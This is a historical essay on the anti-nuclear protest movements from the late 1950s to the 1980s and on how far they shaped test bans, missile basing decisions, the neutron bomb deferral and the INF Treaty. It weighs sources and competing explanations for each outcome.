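The campaign outside Japan began with prominent individuals. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) and wrote the newspaper advertisement that launched it in November 1957. The advertisement, signed by 48 well-known Americans, called on all countries to stop nuclear testing at once. SANE grew to about 25,000 members, according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear Protest Movements*. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling released a petition for a test ban treaty signed by 11,000 scientists from 49 countries, including 2,875 Americans. That Easter, British protesters marched from London to Aldermaston, the site of the country's nuclear weapons research establishment. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament then made the march an annual event. It mainly demanded that Britain give up its own bomb, which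 no British government did.

President Eisenhower wanted to halt the tests, but Strauss and the Pentagon argued that testing kept the United States ahead of the Soviet Union. In May 1954, two months after Castle Bravo, Eisenhower told the National Security Council that a moratorium would put the Russians on the spot. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he said. But he was reluctant to overrule the commission, and the tests went on for another four years.

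The Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests at the end of March 1958, which put Washington under heavy pressure to do the same. In April the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned a private meeting of advisers that the United States could lose allies such as Japan, Germany and Britain. He asked whether the country wanted better weapons "at the cost of the moral isolation of the United States". His warning is good evidence that opinion abroad mattered, because he had no reason to flatter the protesters in private and the decision followed within four months.

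Technical advice also changed that spring. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported in March that by the end of the year the United States should lead in nearly every weight class of weapon, so a halt would preserve its advantage. The panel also thought that monitoring stations, inspections and overflights could verify a ban, but admitted that underground tests would be hard to detect. Over the summer, experts from both sides agreed on a plan for 170 monitoring posts. On 22 August Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did so too, with talks to begin on 31 October. He had been willing to consider a moratorium since 1954, when protest was already strong in Japan, so the new advice probably explains much of the timing of his offer, while world opinion better explains why he wanted a moratorium.

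All three countries hurried to finish tests before the talks, and the world total for 1958 reached 116. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* records none in 1959. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in 1960. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin and under pressure from the Soviet military. The United States followed with underground tests two weeks later and resumed atmospheric tests the next spring. Khrushchev faced no elections and no independent protest movement, and foreign opinion didn't stop him. On the outcome scale, the moratorium counts as a delay of just under three years. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year.

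### Women Strike for Peace and the treaty

The return of fallout brought new people into the campaign. On 22 September 1961 Dagmar Wilson invited a few women to her home in Washington to plan a one-day strike, and they spread the word by telephone and chain letter. On 1 November, two days after the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, women in some 60 American cities left their homes and jobs to demonstrate. The organisers estimated the turnout at 50,000, but *The Power of Women Strike for Peace* (Robinson 2021) notes that the group's historian could not verify the number.

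Many of the organisers belonged to SANE but thought its male leaders were too slow. Anti-communist accusations had damaged SANE and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, so the new group kept no membership list that investigators could demand. Its members lobbied Congress, called for boycotts of fresh milk and sent 50 women to the disarmament talks in Geneva. They wore hats and white gloves and brought their children. When the House Un-American Activities Committee summoned 14 of them in December 1962, supporters filled the room with children and handed the witnesses roses. The hearing strengthened the group and made the congressmen look foolish.

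By then the negotiations had stalled over inspections. A test in the air is easy to detect from a distance, but an underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. They thought eight to ten visits a year would be enough and were willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev offered two or three. The dispute rested partly on a mistake by the US Air Force, which had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. Secrecy kept the error hidden for years.

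Cousins helped restart the talks. Pope John XXIII had asked him to see Khrushchev about relations with the Vatican, and President Kennedy used the visit to tell Khrushchev that he wanted a treaty. According to Wittner's *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*, Cousins met Khrushchev in December 1962 and again in April 1963, when he spent six hours persuading Khrushchev that the quarrel over inspections was an honest misunderstanding. Cousins then urged Kennedy to give a speech offering a new approach to the Soviet Union, and Kennedy's speechwriter drew on Cousins's draft. Kennedy gave the speech at American University in Washington on 10 June. Negotiators met in Moscow in mid-July and agreed within two weeks to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, and the Senate approved it in September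 by 80 votes to 19.

This is an unusually clear case of an inside-outside strategy, but Cousins's diplomacy was not itself protest. Wittner argues that leading a movement added to Cousins's influence. Cousins was also a famous editor travelling at the Pope's request, and it is hard to say which of these got him access to Khrushchev.

### Why the powers settled for a partial ban

Wittner holds that protest led directly to both the moratorium and the treaty, according to a Wilson Center account of a talk. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the superpowers came close to nuclear war, is only a partial alternative explanation. It made both sides keener on an agreement, which helps explain why the leaders tried again, but it doesn't explain why they agreed on this particular treaty. Eisenhower had already proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, and Khrushchev kept rejecting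 a partial ban until late spring 1963, more than six months after the crisis.

Kennedy himself worried most about the spread of nuclear weapons. In March 1963 he said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and he especially wanted to stop or isolate China. The National Security Archive's *The Test Ban Challenge* shows that American officials had connected a test ban with this problem from the start. Khrushchev had reasons to agree, since he feared a West German bomb and was quarrelling with China. Concern about proliferation best explains why both governments persisted for so long. It explains the final text less well, because a new nuclear power could still develop weapons by testing underground. Some of Kennedy's advisers recognised this but "believed it was worth a try". The historian Richard Rhodes, whom the Nuclear Museum quotes, thinks the treaty did slow proliferation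 somewhat by making tests much more expensive.

Negotiators could ban tests in the air without sending inspectors into the Soviet Union, because such tests were easy to detect. This explains the treaty's scope, but not why either side wanted a ban that left the arms race free to continue. Protest against fallout explains that, at least on the American side, because fallout was the one problem that a partial ban would largely solve. Kennedy presented the treaty to the public as an end to the tests that had "so alarmed mankind". His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later said that Women Strike for Peace, SANE and Pauling had done more to persuade Kennedy than the arms controllers inside the government. Officials rarely give protesters such credit, but Wiesner's remark appeared in print only in 1970, and Robinson, who repeats it, has worked with Women Strike for Peace.

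Public support also helped in the Senate. Unlike the Geneva Protocol in 1926, the treaty had an organised campaign behind it, led by a citizens' committee that Cousins ran in cooperation with the White House. Kennedy still had to satisfy the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose opposition could have defeated the treaty. They accepted it on conditions that included continued underground testing.

Protest probably made a ban on tests that spread fallout much more likely, but did little to restrain the development of weapons. Even its effect on the ban is uncertain, because the Lucky Dragon incident and the measurements of strontium in milk would have alarmed many people without any organised campaign. Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017* gives figures showing how testing changed.

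| Countries and period | Tests in the atmosphere or under water | Underground tests |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Soviet Union and Britain, 1945 to 1963 | 457 | 136 |
| United States, Soviet Union and Britain, 1964 to 1992 | 0 | 1,199 |
| France and China, 1960 to 1963 | 4 | 5 |
| France and China, 1964 to 1996 | 69 | 177 |

The three signatories averaged about 31 tests a year before 1964. From then until the last American test in 1992, they averaged about 41 a year, all underground. They have kept to the ban on atmospheric tests for more than sixty years. France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980.

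The treaty also removed the issue that had united many of the protesters. Women Strike for Peace turned mainly to the Vietnam War, although some of its leaders kept working for a complete test ban. Governments signed one in 1996, after the freeze campaign of the 1980s and the closure of the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has never entered into force.

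### Sweden

Sweden began a nuclear weapons programme in the 1940s and was capable of building a bomb by the late 1950s. Unlike the American and Soviet programmes, it depended on a single governing party, the Social Democrats, who had to answer to Swedish voters. In the 1950s most Swedes and most leading Social Democrats favoured a bomb. By the 1960s opposition was widespread, and a decision to go ahead could have split the party. The government formally gave up the programme in 1968, the year Sweden signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

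Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, writes that grassroots groups, including the Action Group against Swedish Nuclear Bombs, strengthened opposition among both the public and politicians. But there were also strong military and financial arguments against the bomb. A small arsenal might have deterred nobody and drawn Sweden into a war it could otherwise have avoided. It would also have taken money from the welfare state, the party's main achievement.

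The cost was partly a political matter, because whether a bomb is too expensive depends on what else voters want, and a campaign can make ministers less willing to pay for it. The split in the party is harder to interpret. It gave the protesters influence over the people with the veto, since leaders who feared losing half their members had a reason to listen. But the party might have divided over money and strategy even without the protests. The divided councils raised the same problem, and here there is only one country to study.

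Harrison estimates that protest raised the chance of Sweden giving up the bomb by 1 to 15 percentage points. This is a guess based on a few hours' research, and Harrison admits to not having examined the case in detail. An effect that small is believable because the government had many other reasons to stop. Sweden has never restarted the programme since cancelling it.

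## The Sentinel missile defence, the neutron bomb and the MX missile, 1967 to 1983

The Swedish debate was about whether to have nuclear weapons at all. Few American politicians asked that question about the United States, but the government still had to find somewhere to put each new weapon. Between 1967 and 1983, opposition in or near the proposed sites helped to keep the Sentinel missile defence, the neutron bomb and the MX missile out of the places that planners had first chosen. Opponents had less success against the weapons themselves.

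### Sentinel and Safeguard

Sentinel was a system for shooting down incoming nuclear missiles with nuclear-armed interceptors. The long-range Spartan would explode above the atmosphere, and the short-range Sprint would attack whatever got past it. According to the National Security Archive, the Johnson administration decided to build the system in mid-1967 under pressure from the Joint Chiefs of Staff and hawks in Congress. Defence secretary Robert McNamara did not want to speed up the arms race with the Soviet Union, so he justified Sentinel as protection against a future Chinese threat. The plan called for 480 Spartans and 192 Sprints (Lang 2015, *Today in Space and Missile Defense History*). The website nuclearabms.info gives a price of $5 billion, excluding research and running costs.

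In the second half of 1968 the army told Congress that it was acquiring land near Boston, Chicago and Seattle. Some of the sites it considered were in desirable suburbs. Demonstrations began late that year, and marchers shouted "No bombs in the backyard!", according to Time's *Shelving the Safeguard*. At a congressional hearing in January 1969, Representative Sidney Yates of Illinois described significant protest in Chicago, Detroit, Seattle and Los Angeles (U.S. Congress, *Sentinel Anti-Ballistic Missile System*). On 29 January opponents raised their concerns at an army meeting in Boston, and Senator Edward Kennedy then wrote to Melvin Laird, the new defence secretary. In February Laird stopped all land purchases and construction while the Nixon administration reviewed the programme.

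Scientists supplied the technical case against Sentinel. In March 1968 the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin argued in Scientific American that an attacker could defeat such a system with decoys and other cheap devices. Senator Edward Kennedy also sponsored a long critical study, which Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's former science adviser, helped to edit. But Time's *The ABM*, an article from the height of the dispute, notes that most of the issues were old and had not aroused such feeling before. It attributes the change partly to the army having started to choose sites. Opposition from suburban residents seems to have won the scientists an audience in Congress that they had previously lacked, while the scientists' work gave residents a better argument than not wanting warheads nearby.

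On 14 March 1969 Nixon announced a revised system called Safeguard. It used the same two interceptors, but the first sites would be near Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota, to protect Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based nuclear force. Nixon still wanted 12 sites, and the National Security Archive describes Safeguard's missions as essentially the same as Sentinel's. The growing Soviet missile force gave Nixon a strategic reason to defend the silos first, but protest better explains why the army had to leave the suburbs.

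Far fewer people lived near the new sites. Activists planned a demonstration in North Dakota for 16 May 1970 and expected thousands of people from five states. The town of Nekoma, near one of the sites, had 87 residents, and its mayor told businesses to close for the day.

The dispute continued after the move, which suggests that location was not the only objection. On 6 August 1969, Safeguard survived in the Senate by one vote, cast by Vice-President Spiro Agnew, according to nuclearabms.info. Nixon then used the programme as a bargaining counter in arms talks with Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed each country two sites, and a protocol of 1974 cut this to one. The United States finished the Grand Forks site in 1975 and shut most of it down within months.

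Protest probably contributed to the treaty, though how much is unclear. Safeguard had survived in the Senate by one vote and so was unlikely to grow into a national defence, which meant Nixon was giving up something Congress might never have funded. Safeguard's supporters could argue that the Soviet Union would have had no reason to negotiate if the Senate had rejected it. The cost of the Vietnam War and doubts about whether the system would work also weakened the case for building more. On the outcome scale, suburban protesters won a relocation in 1969, and the treaty turned it into a restriction that lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

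### The neutron bomb

A neutron bomb is a small hydrogen warhead that releases more of its energy as radiation and less as blast and heat. The Sprint interceptor briefly carried one before the army retired it. In the mid-1970s the Pentagon wanted new versions for artillery shells and for the Lance, a missile with a range of about 75 miles. If the Soviets invaded West Germany, these weapons would kill their tank crews and do less damage to the surrounding towns. Critics feared that NATO would be more willing to use a weapon that did less damage, and so more likely to start a nuclear war.

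On 6 June 1977 the Washington Post reported that money for the neutron bomb was in the budget of the federal energy research agency. Van Dijk's *Prelude to the Euromissile Crisis* (2015) uses Dutch, German and American documents to reconstruct the dispute that followed. Washington had discussed the warhead with its NATO allies in 1976, and none had objected. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, later said that without the Post's articles the warheads "would have been deployed and nobody would have noticed". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb* (2017), which quotes the remark, says he was probably right. The trigger event was publicity alone, since nobody had been hurt. In August 1977 Americans favoured building the weapon by 44% to 37%, but by 1978 opposition had risen to 47%.

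The strongest campaign was in the Netherlands. The Dutch Communist Party had lost five of its seven seats in the lower house that May and needed a popular cause. In August it launched "Stop the Neutron Bomb" with support from Moscow and East Germany, and the campaign eventually collected 1.2 million signatures in a country of about 14 million people. The CIA and the Dutch security service knew about the communist role but acknowledged that the public opposition was genuine. Dutch churches and many officials opposed the weapon. Within weeks of the Post's report, officials in the foreign and defence ministries were warning in memoranda that it would make nuclear war more likely. Roelof Kruisinga, the defence minister, resigned over the issue on 3 March 1978. Five days later the lower house passed a non-binding resolution against producing the weapon.

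The Dutch could not stop American production by a vote, but they had influence because Carter did not want to build a weapon for Europe unless European governments said they would take it. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, insisted that the decision to produce it should be purely American, and that West Germany should not be the only country to host it. Belgium and the Netherlands were the two most suitable other hosts. If both refused, Schmidt's condition about hosting would not be met, and Carter would take the blame for a weapon that nobody had publicly asked for.

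Private warnings show that public opposition to the neutron bomb worried American officials early on. In July 1977 the secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, told Carter that the Europeans would accept the weapon under pressure but "would breathe easier if you should cancel". That November two members of the National Security Council staff wrote, "No amount of public education will mute this criticism."

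By March 1978 diplomats had worked out a compromise. The United States would announce production of the neutron bomb and offer not to deploy it if the Soviet Union gave up its new SS-20 missiles. NATO's secretary general would declare the alliance's support, and reluctant governments, including the Dutch, would make no comment. Carter refused to go ahead because the plan did not show that any country would accept the weapon. On 4 April he asked the West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, whether West Germany would deploy it alone, and Genscher could only repeat the official position.

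Carter had been moving towards cancelling the neutron bomb. In *Carter and the Neutron Bomb*, an April 1978 broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, a commentator said that advisers had used an urgent cable from Schmidt to get him to reconsider. On 7 April, Carter (1978) deferred production in *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President*. He also ordered new warheads for the Lance missile and the eight-inch gun, designed so that the neutron components could be added later.

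After going through the archives, van Dijk finds no evidence that Dutch resistance determined Carter's decision, and thinks he was responding to a general lack of political support. Two people who followed the decision closely, including Brown, told van Dijk that opposition from Andrew Young, the American ambassador to the United Nations, had been decisive. *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981* (Viola, 2015) rejects European resistance as the explanation and argues that Carter doubted the weapon's military value because he feared that using it would lead to all-out nuclear war. But Viola also quotes a note from August 1978 in which Carter says he would produce and deploy the weapon "if Europeans will commit to accept them". Carter would hardly have written that if he had thought the weapon useless. His doubts probably made him willing to give it up, but without the public opposition he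 would have had little reason to demand the allies' open support.

Work on the weapon continued quietly. Viola concludes that the United States made neutron components between 1978 and 1980 but did not assemble them. According to a 1981 newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, Carter authorised the components, although Air & Space Forces Magazine says the components were to wait for a separate decision. In March 1980 Carter told a visiting Bavarian politician that "we are still building the neutron bomb".

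President Reagan bypassed the allies by not asking them for anything. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 7* (1981), dated 6 August, authorised the production of certain weapons and their storage in the United States only. Censors blacked out the weapons' name, but an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists thinks they were almost certainly neutron warheads. Four days later, the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, announced that assembly had begun and that the weapons could be overseas within hours (Rogers, 2023, *The United States Announces Production of Neutron Bombs*).

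The opponents had therefore delayed the finished weapon by about three years and kept it out of Europe for good. Keeping it out of Europe mattered because the neutron bomb was of little use against Soviet tanks while it was stored in the United States. However, NATO had already turned to longer-range missiles, which it decided in 1979 to place in Western Europe. The neutron warheads stayed in storage until the end of the Cold War made them unnecessary. In 2003, the United States destroyed the last of its nuclear artillery shells, which was a neutron type.

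### The MX missile

The MX was a large, accurate missile with ten warheads, each about 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Air Force feared that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy American ones in their fixed silos. In 1979 Carter approved a plan to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in the deserts of Utah and Nevada, so that the Soviet Union would not know which shelters held them.

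Each missile would have 23 shelters, a mile apart, according to EBSCO. To be sure of destroying all 200 missiles, the Soviet Union would have to use at least 4,600 warheads, one for every shelter. Granum, in *Remarks by the Deputy Press Secretary on the President's Decision on Deployment*, gave the White House's view that this would stabilise the balance between the superpowers and might even allow both to reduce their forces. But the plan would work only if the number of Soviet warheads was limited, and the Senate never ratified the treaty meant to limit them. *The Orchid and the Missile*, a memoir by an ecologist who worked for Utah's MX office, describes raising this objection with an undersecretary of defence. When the official replied that it would be easy to build more shelters because the area was basically wasteland, the ecologist answered, "Sir, what you call wasteland, I call home."

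Many people in Utah and Nevada welcomed the MX plan at first because it promised jobs in a poor region and supporting the armed forces seemed patriotic. Bradley's *The MX Missile Project* describes how Beaver County, Utah, considered what an influx of 12,000 to 105,000 construction workers would do to it. Utah's Democratic governor, Scott Matheson, called the MX "the most important public policy decision in Utah's history", according to Deseret News' *How the MX missile fits into the U.S. defense strategy* (1980).

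The early opponents had little in common. Taylor Rose, writing for the American Historical Association (2022), traces the opposition partly to the Sagebrush Rebellion, a loose movement of ranchers and others who wanted less federal control over western land. Some ranchers expected to lose their grazing. In October 1979 the Western Shoshone Sacred Lands Association sued the government, arguing that the plan violated the 1863 Treaty of Ruby Valley, under which the Western Shoshone claimed the land. The Sierra Club, a conservation group, worried about water and wildlife, and SANE, the test ban group of the 1950s, opposed the missile as part of the arms race. Many of them worked together in the Great Basin MX Alliance, which High Country News says also included miners, academics and state officials.

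Ranchers and environmentalists usually disagreed about how to manage public land, but they could set that dispute aside because they only needed to agree that the shelters should not be built there. Recent fights over data-centre sites have produced similar alliances. The size of the project also helped. One economist estimated that the Air Force would have to fence off 25,000 square miles. Time's *Mormon leaders protest* puts the affected area at about the size of New Jersey, roughly a third of that, but even the smaller area would have covered parts of dozens of valleys.

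All these groups could share the fear of becoming a target. According to Utah Humanities' *Citizen Activists Derail MX Missile System*, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs told residents, "We're sorry that someone has to be the bull's-eye". Activists disagreed about which argument counted most. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Diverse group closes ranks to oppose MX deployment*, the Nevada organiser Joe Griggs said opposition would not have developed without defence experts who could show that the plan made the country less safe. Another opponent told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that moral objections had become the most important. Both were describing their own campaign, and different arguments probably persuaded different people.

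On 5 May 1981 the leaders of the Mormon church came out against the plan. About 70% of Utah's people were Mormons, as were Matheson and the state's entire congressional delegation. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *First Presidency Statement on Basing of MX Missile* (1981) condemned the arms race and warned that the shelters would draw an attack on the region, use scarce water and damage the local ecology. It added that the leaders would object to such a concentration of missiles anywhere in the country, which made it harder to dismiss them as simply wanting the missiles in another state. They asked the government to find an alternative, but not to scrap the MX. The ecologist remembers the statement slowly moving church members from strong support to a more equivocal position. The campaign was already about two years old when the statement came out, so the church strengthened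 a movement that others had built.

Meanwhile, state officials were examining the Air Force's draft environmental study, which filled 14 volumes and had cost $45 million. The ecologist checked proposed sites on foot and found one on a stand of wild orchids by a spring that the study did not mention. A survey of annual plants was dated mid-February 1979, when the nearest weather station had recorded a metre of snow, and the ecologist concluded that someone had made up the data. This account is one participant's recollection, but the state's involvement clearly gave the opponents technical help that ranchers could not have afforded.

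On 2 October 1981 Reagan dropped the shelters and said he would put a limited number of MX missiles in existing silos. In remarks published by the Reagan Library (1981), he argued that "no matter how many shelters we might build", the Soviet Union could build more missiles just as cheaply and more quickly. A reporter asked whether the real reasons were the Mormon church and Paul Laxalt, a Republican senator from Nevada and a close friend of the president. Reagan denied that Laxalt had persuaded him and cited the Townes panel, a group of experts that had studied basing options for the Pentagon.

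The strategic objection was sound, and independent experts had been making it for years. But Reagan had just said that the shelters would be no safer than the existing silos, where he was now putting the missiles. His argument was a good reason not to spend billions on shelters, but it didn't solve the problem they were meant to solve. In November 1982, he called the idea of moving missiles among shelters "fundamentally sound" after all (Reagan Library, 1982). He now objected that the price had grown to $40 billion to $50 billion, and that the demands on westerners' water and land, and the disruption to their lives, seemed unreasonable.

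Reagan did not credit the protesters, but by 1982 he was using one of their main arguments. He also had political reasons to listen to them. Laxalt and Jake Garn, a Republican senator from Utah, had called for Senate hearings on the basing plan in 1980, and they reportedly had a bitter meeting with Reagan two weeks before the announcement. Many of the plan's rural opponents had voted for him. Neither state had a formal veto over missiles on federal land, so the opponents' best chance was to persuade a president who relied on some of them for support. Reagan might have cancelled such an expensive and doubtful plan anyway, particularly since he had inherited it from a defeated rival, but opposition in the West probably made cancellation more likely and quicker.

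The Air Force next proposed packing the silos closely together, on the theory that the first Soviet warheads to explode would destroy the ones behind them. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Peacekeeper and the Protestors*, the Pentagon then argued that the MX could survive a first strike and still threaten hardened Soviet targets. Congress refused to pay for the new silos in December 1982, but the following year it agreed to put the missiles in Minuteman silos in Wyoming. In 1985 Congress limited the force to 50 missiles until someone found a safer way to base them. Nobody did, and the Air Force kept the 50 missiles in Wyoming until 2005.

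The missiles planned for Utah and Nevada were based elsewhere, but losing the shelters also reduced their number. The Air Force had wanted 200 and got 50, largely because it never found a place for the rest that was both safe from attack and acceptable to Congress.

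## Missiles in Europe, the nuclear freeze and the closing of a Soviet test site, 1979 to 1991

When President Carter put off the neutron bomb in 1978, European governments were already more worried about the SS-20, a new Soviet missile that could reach Western Europe but not the American mainland. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, had warned in October 1977 that the superpowers' talks on intercontinental missiles left out weapons of this range. NATO's strategy was to respond in proportion to any attack, but the alliance had nothing to match the SS-20. An American president might have to choose between abandoning Europe and launching intercontinental missiles, risking Soviet retaliation against American cities. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker argue in *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It* that NATO's response was at least as much about the alliance's own credibility as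 about the Soviet threat.

### The missiles and the marches

On 12 December 1979 NATO announced that it would station 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles, all American, in Western Europe while seeking an arms control agreement with Moscow. Time's *Meting Moscow’s Threat* gives their ranges as about 1,000 and 1,500 miles respectively. West Germany would take all the Pershings and some of the cruise missiles, and Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands would take the rest. The first would arrive in late 1983 unless the talks succeeded, so opponents had four years to press the government of each host country.

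The Pershing II frightened people because it was fast. The peace movement and the Soviet government said it would reach its targets in five to eight minutes, while NATO's experts said 15 to 20. Gassert and colleagues explain that Soviet sensors would have detected a launch only after about ten minutes, which accounts for most of the difference.

In September 1981 a few dozen women walked from Cardiff to Greenham Common, an air base in southern England that was due to receive 96 cruise missiles, and set up a camp at its gates. About 300,000 people demonstrated in Bonn, the West German capital, in October, and about 400,000 in Amsterdam in November. In December 1982 some 30,000 women joined hands around the nine-mile fence at Greenham Common. The largest protests came in October 1983, when several hundred thousand people gathered in Bonn, others formed a human chain of about 108 kilometres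 between Stuttgart and Ulm, and about 550,000 marched in The Hague.

Deployment still began on schedule. The first cruise missiles reached Greenham Common on 14 November 1983. The West German parliament approved the Pershings on 22 November, the first ones arrived within days, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. Earlier that year voters in West Germany and Britain had returned governments committed to the missiles, so neither Helmut Kohl nor Margaret Thatcher had much to fear from the protesters, most of whom had voted for other parties. In West Germany the protests may even have helped the missiles' supporters. Gassert and colleagues think that Schmidt lost power in 1982 partly because much of the Social Democratic Party had turned against the missiles. Kohl, who replaced him, supported the missiles and did not have a divided party.

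President Reagan and others accused the protesters of serving Moscow. Communists did take part, but *Do all paths lead to Moscow?* (Nehring and Ziemann, 2012) describes a movement divided over what peace, security and democracy meant. Its banners also rejected the Soviet SS-20 missile, which a movement under Soviet control would have been very unlikely to do.

The Netherlands was the exception among the host countries. The march in The Hague drew nearly 4% of the Dutch population, more than the 3.5% that campaigners often treat as a threshold for success, and some members of the largest governing party opposed the missiles. The government expected to lose a vote in parliament, so in June 1984 it postponed its decision until November 1985, when it would accept 48 cruise missiles if the Soviet Union had added to its SS-20s. The Soviet Union had, and the government agreed to host the missiles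 from 1988, despite a petition with more than 3.7 million signatures. In December 1987 the superpowers agreed to destroy all missiles of this kind. Dutch protesters had won only a delay, but because of it no missiles had yet reached the Netherlands.

### The freeze campaign

American campaigners made a more modest demand. Randall Forsberg had worked as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm before studying arms control at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1979 Forsberg proposed to a convention of more than 600 peace activists that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, including new missiles and aircraft designed to carry them. Each country could verify that the other had stopped. Kemper writes in *More Than a FREEZE* that Forsberg thought information about the danger of nuclear war would mobilise people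 only if it came with a concrete first step. Some European campaigners complained that the freeze gave too little priority to the missiles about to arrive in their countries.

The organisers planned to build local support before approaching Congress. In the autumn of 1980 voters in western Massachusetts approved the freeze in districts that also voted for Reagan. On 12 June 1982 about a million people marched to Central Park in New York. Cortright (2024), in *Peace Movements and Policy*, estimates that more than 11 million Americans voted for the freeze in referendums that year. By the end of 1982 the freeze had passed in eight or nine states, depending on the count, and 446 New England town meetings had endorsed it. None of these votes was binding, but they showed members of Congress what their constituents wanted.

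Opinion polls consistently put support for the freeze at 70% or more, but Kemper shows that most people wanted it only if it applied to both superpowers, if inspectors could verify it, and if the two arsenals were roughly equal. In 1984, 85% of Americans thought the Soviet Union was hostile and untrustworthy, and 82% opposed unilateral disarmament. Many politicians were therefore able to endorse the freeze and still vote for new missiles.

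Members of Congress took up the freeze proposal in March 1982, before the campaign was ready. Forsberg had called for an immediate halt, and she was disappointed that the version sponsored by Senator Edward Kennedy only asked the superpowers to decide "when and how" to achieve one. The House of Representatives debated the measure for more than 40 hours in 1983, and amendments lengthened it from 16 lines to 152. Leon Panetta, a Democrat from California, told colleagues, "you can interpret anything you want in this resolution". The non-binding resolution passed the House in May by 278 votes to 149 but failed in the Senate. The House also released $625 million for the MX missile that May.

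The campaign had more effect on what the administration said. Robert McFarlane, who later became Reagan's national security adviser, thought the freeze could lose the president funding for weapons and possibly the 1984 election. From the spring of 1982 he ran a group to oppose it, with officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies. Members and their deputies each had to make at least four public appearances within 30 days. That April Reagan declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Terry Dolan, a conservative activist, complained to the White House that the peace movement had co-opted the administration. These details come from Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, which draws on interviews with Reagan's officials, who had little reason to exaggerate the influence of a movement they had tried to defeat.

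Pressure for arms talks came partly through Congress. The administration opened negotiations on long-range missiles in mid-1982, and McFarlane recalled that getting money for weapons required "an arms control policy worthy of the name". After the House refused money for the MX that December, some members, including Al Gore, offered to support the missile if the White House negotiated more seriously. Disarmament groups disliked the bargain because it helped save a missile they wanted to stop. The bargain made the American position more flexible by late 1983, but the talks remained deadlocked.

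Reagan easily defeated Walter Mondale, a supporter of the freeze, in the 1984 election. By then Reagan was also promising peace and disarmament, on the advice of campaign strategists who thought fear of nuclear war was "a huge vulnerability". The superpowers never agreed to a freeze, and American military spending continued to rise. Harrison puts the movement's effect on Reagan's change of approach at 20 to 40 percentage points, a guess based on as little research as the one about Sweden. It is easy to believe that the movement affected Reagan's rhetoric and the start of talks, because both changes came in 1982, before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985.

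### The dispute over the INF Treaty

On 8 December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by mid-1991 they had scrapped 1,846 Soviet missiles and 846 American ones. *The Nation* later argued that "in some respects the peace movement owns this agreement". President George H. W. Bush took the opposite view in 1992: "We said 'peace through strength,' and it worked." According to Geiger's *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option*, Kohl counted holding to the 1979 decision among the greatest successes of his career.

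The treaty's central idea was the zero option, under which the United States would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Reagan proposed it on 18 November 1981, five weeks after the march in Bonn. That night Richard Burt, a State Department official, joked to Mary Kaldor, a leader of the European campaign, that "we got the idea from your banners", which had opposed cruise, Pershing and SS-20 missiles alike. But within the US government the proposal came from Richard Perle, a Pentagon official who distrusted arms control, and the West German government had also been pressing for it.

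Thomas Graham, then a senior arms control official, told Wittner that the administration wanted the talks to fail so that deployment could go ahead. Moscow seemed certain to refuse to give up 1,100 missiles for missiles that the United States had not yet built. Other officials denied this motive, but all of them connected the proposal with antinuclear feeling, and Reagan wrote that it "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe". Whether or not the offer was sincere, the administration would have had much less reason to make it without the protests.

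The allies found it hard to withdraw an offer made for show. Thatcher had accepted the zero option "in the hope that the Soviets would never accept". When an agreement came close in February 1987, the British foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, told West Germany's foreign minister that he had reservations, but the allies had promised zero for years and could not reject it. The American secretary of state, George Shultz, thought a reversal would be "political dynamite". Without that promise, the outcome might have been closer to the United States' second choice, a March 1983 proposal for equal numbers of missiles on each side, which would have left some of them in Europe.

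The case for NATO's firmness is also strong. The Soviet Union rejected zero when the American missiles were only planned and accepted it after they had arrived. In October 1986, while preparing for a summit, Gorbachev privately described the Pershing II to colleagues as "a gun pressed to our temple". ENRS's *NATO's Double-Track Decision* dates the beginning of the end of Soviet superpower status to NATO's 1979 decision, because the Soviet leadership could neither give up its missiles nor compete. But the Soviets responded to deployment by walking out of the talks, and no agreement came for four years. Thatcher and Kohl, who had done most to get the missiles into Europe, were also unenthusiastic about the treaty that removed them.

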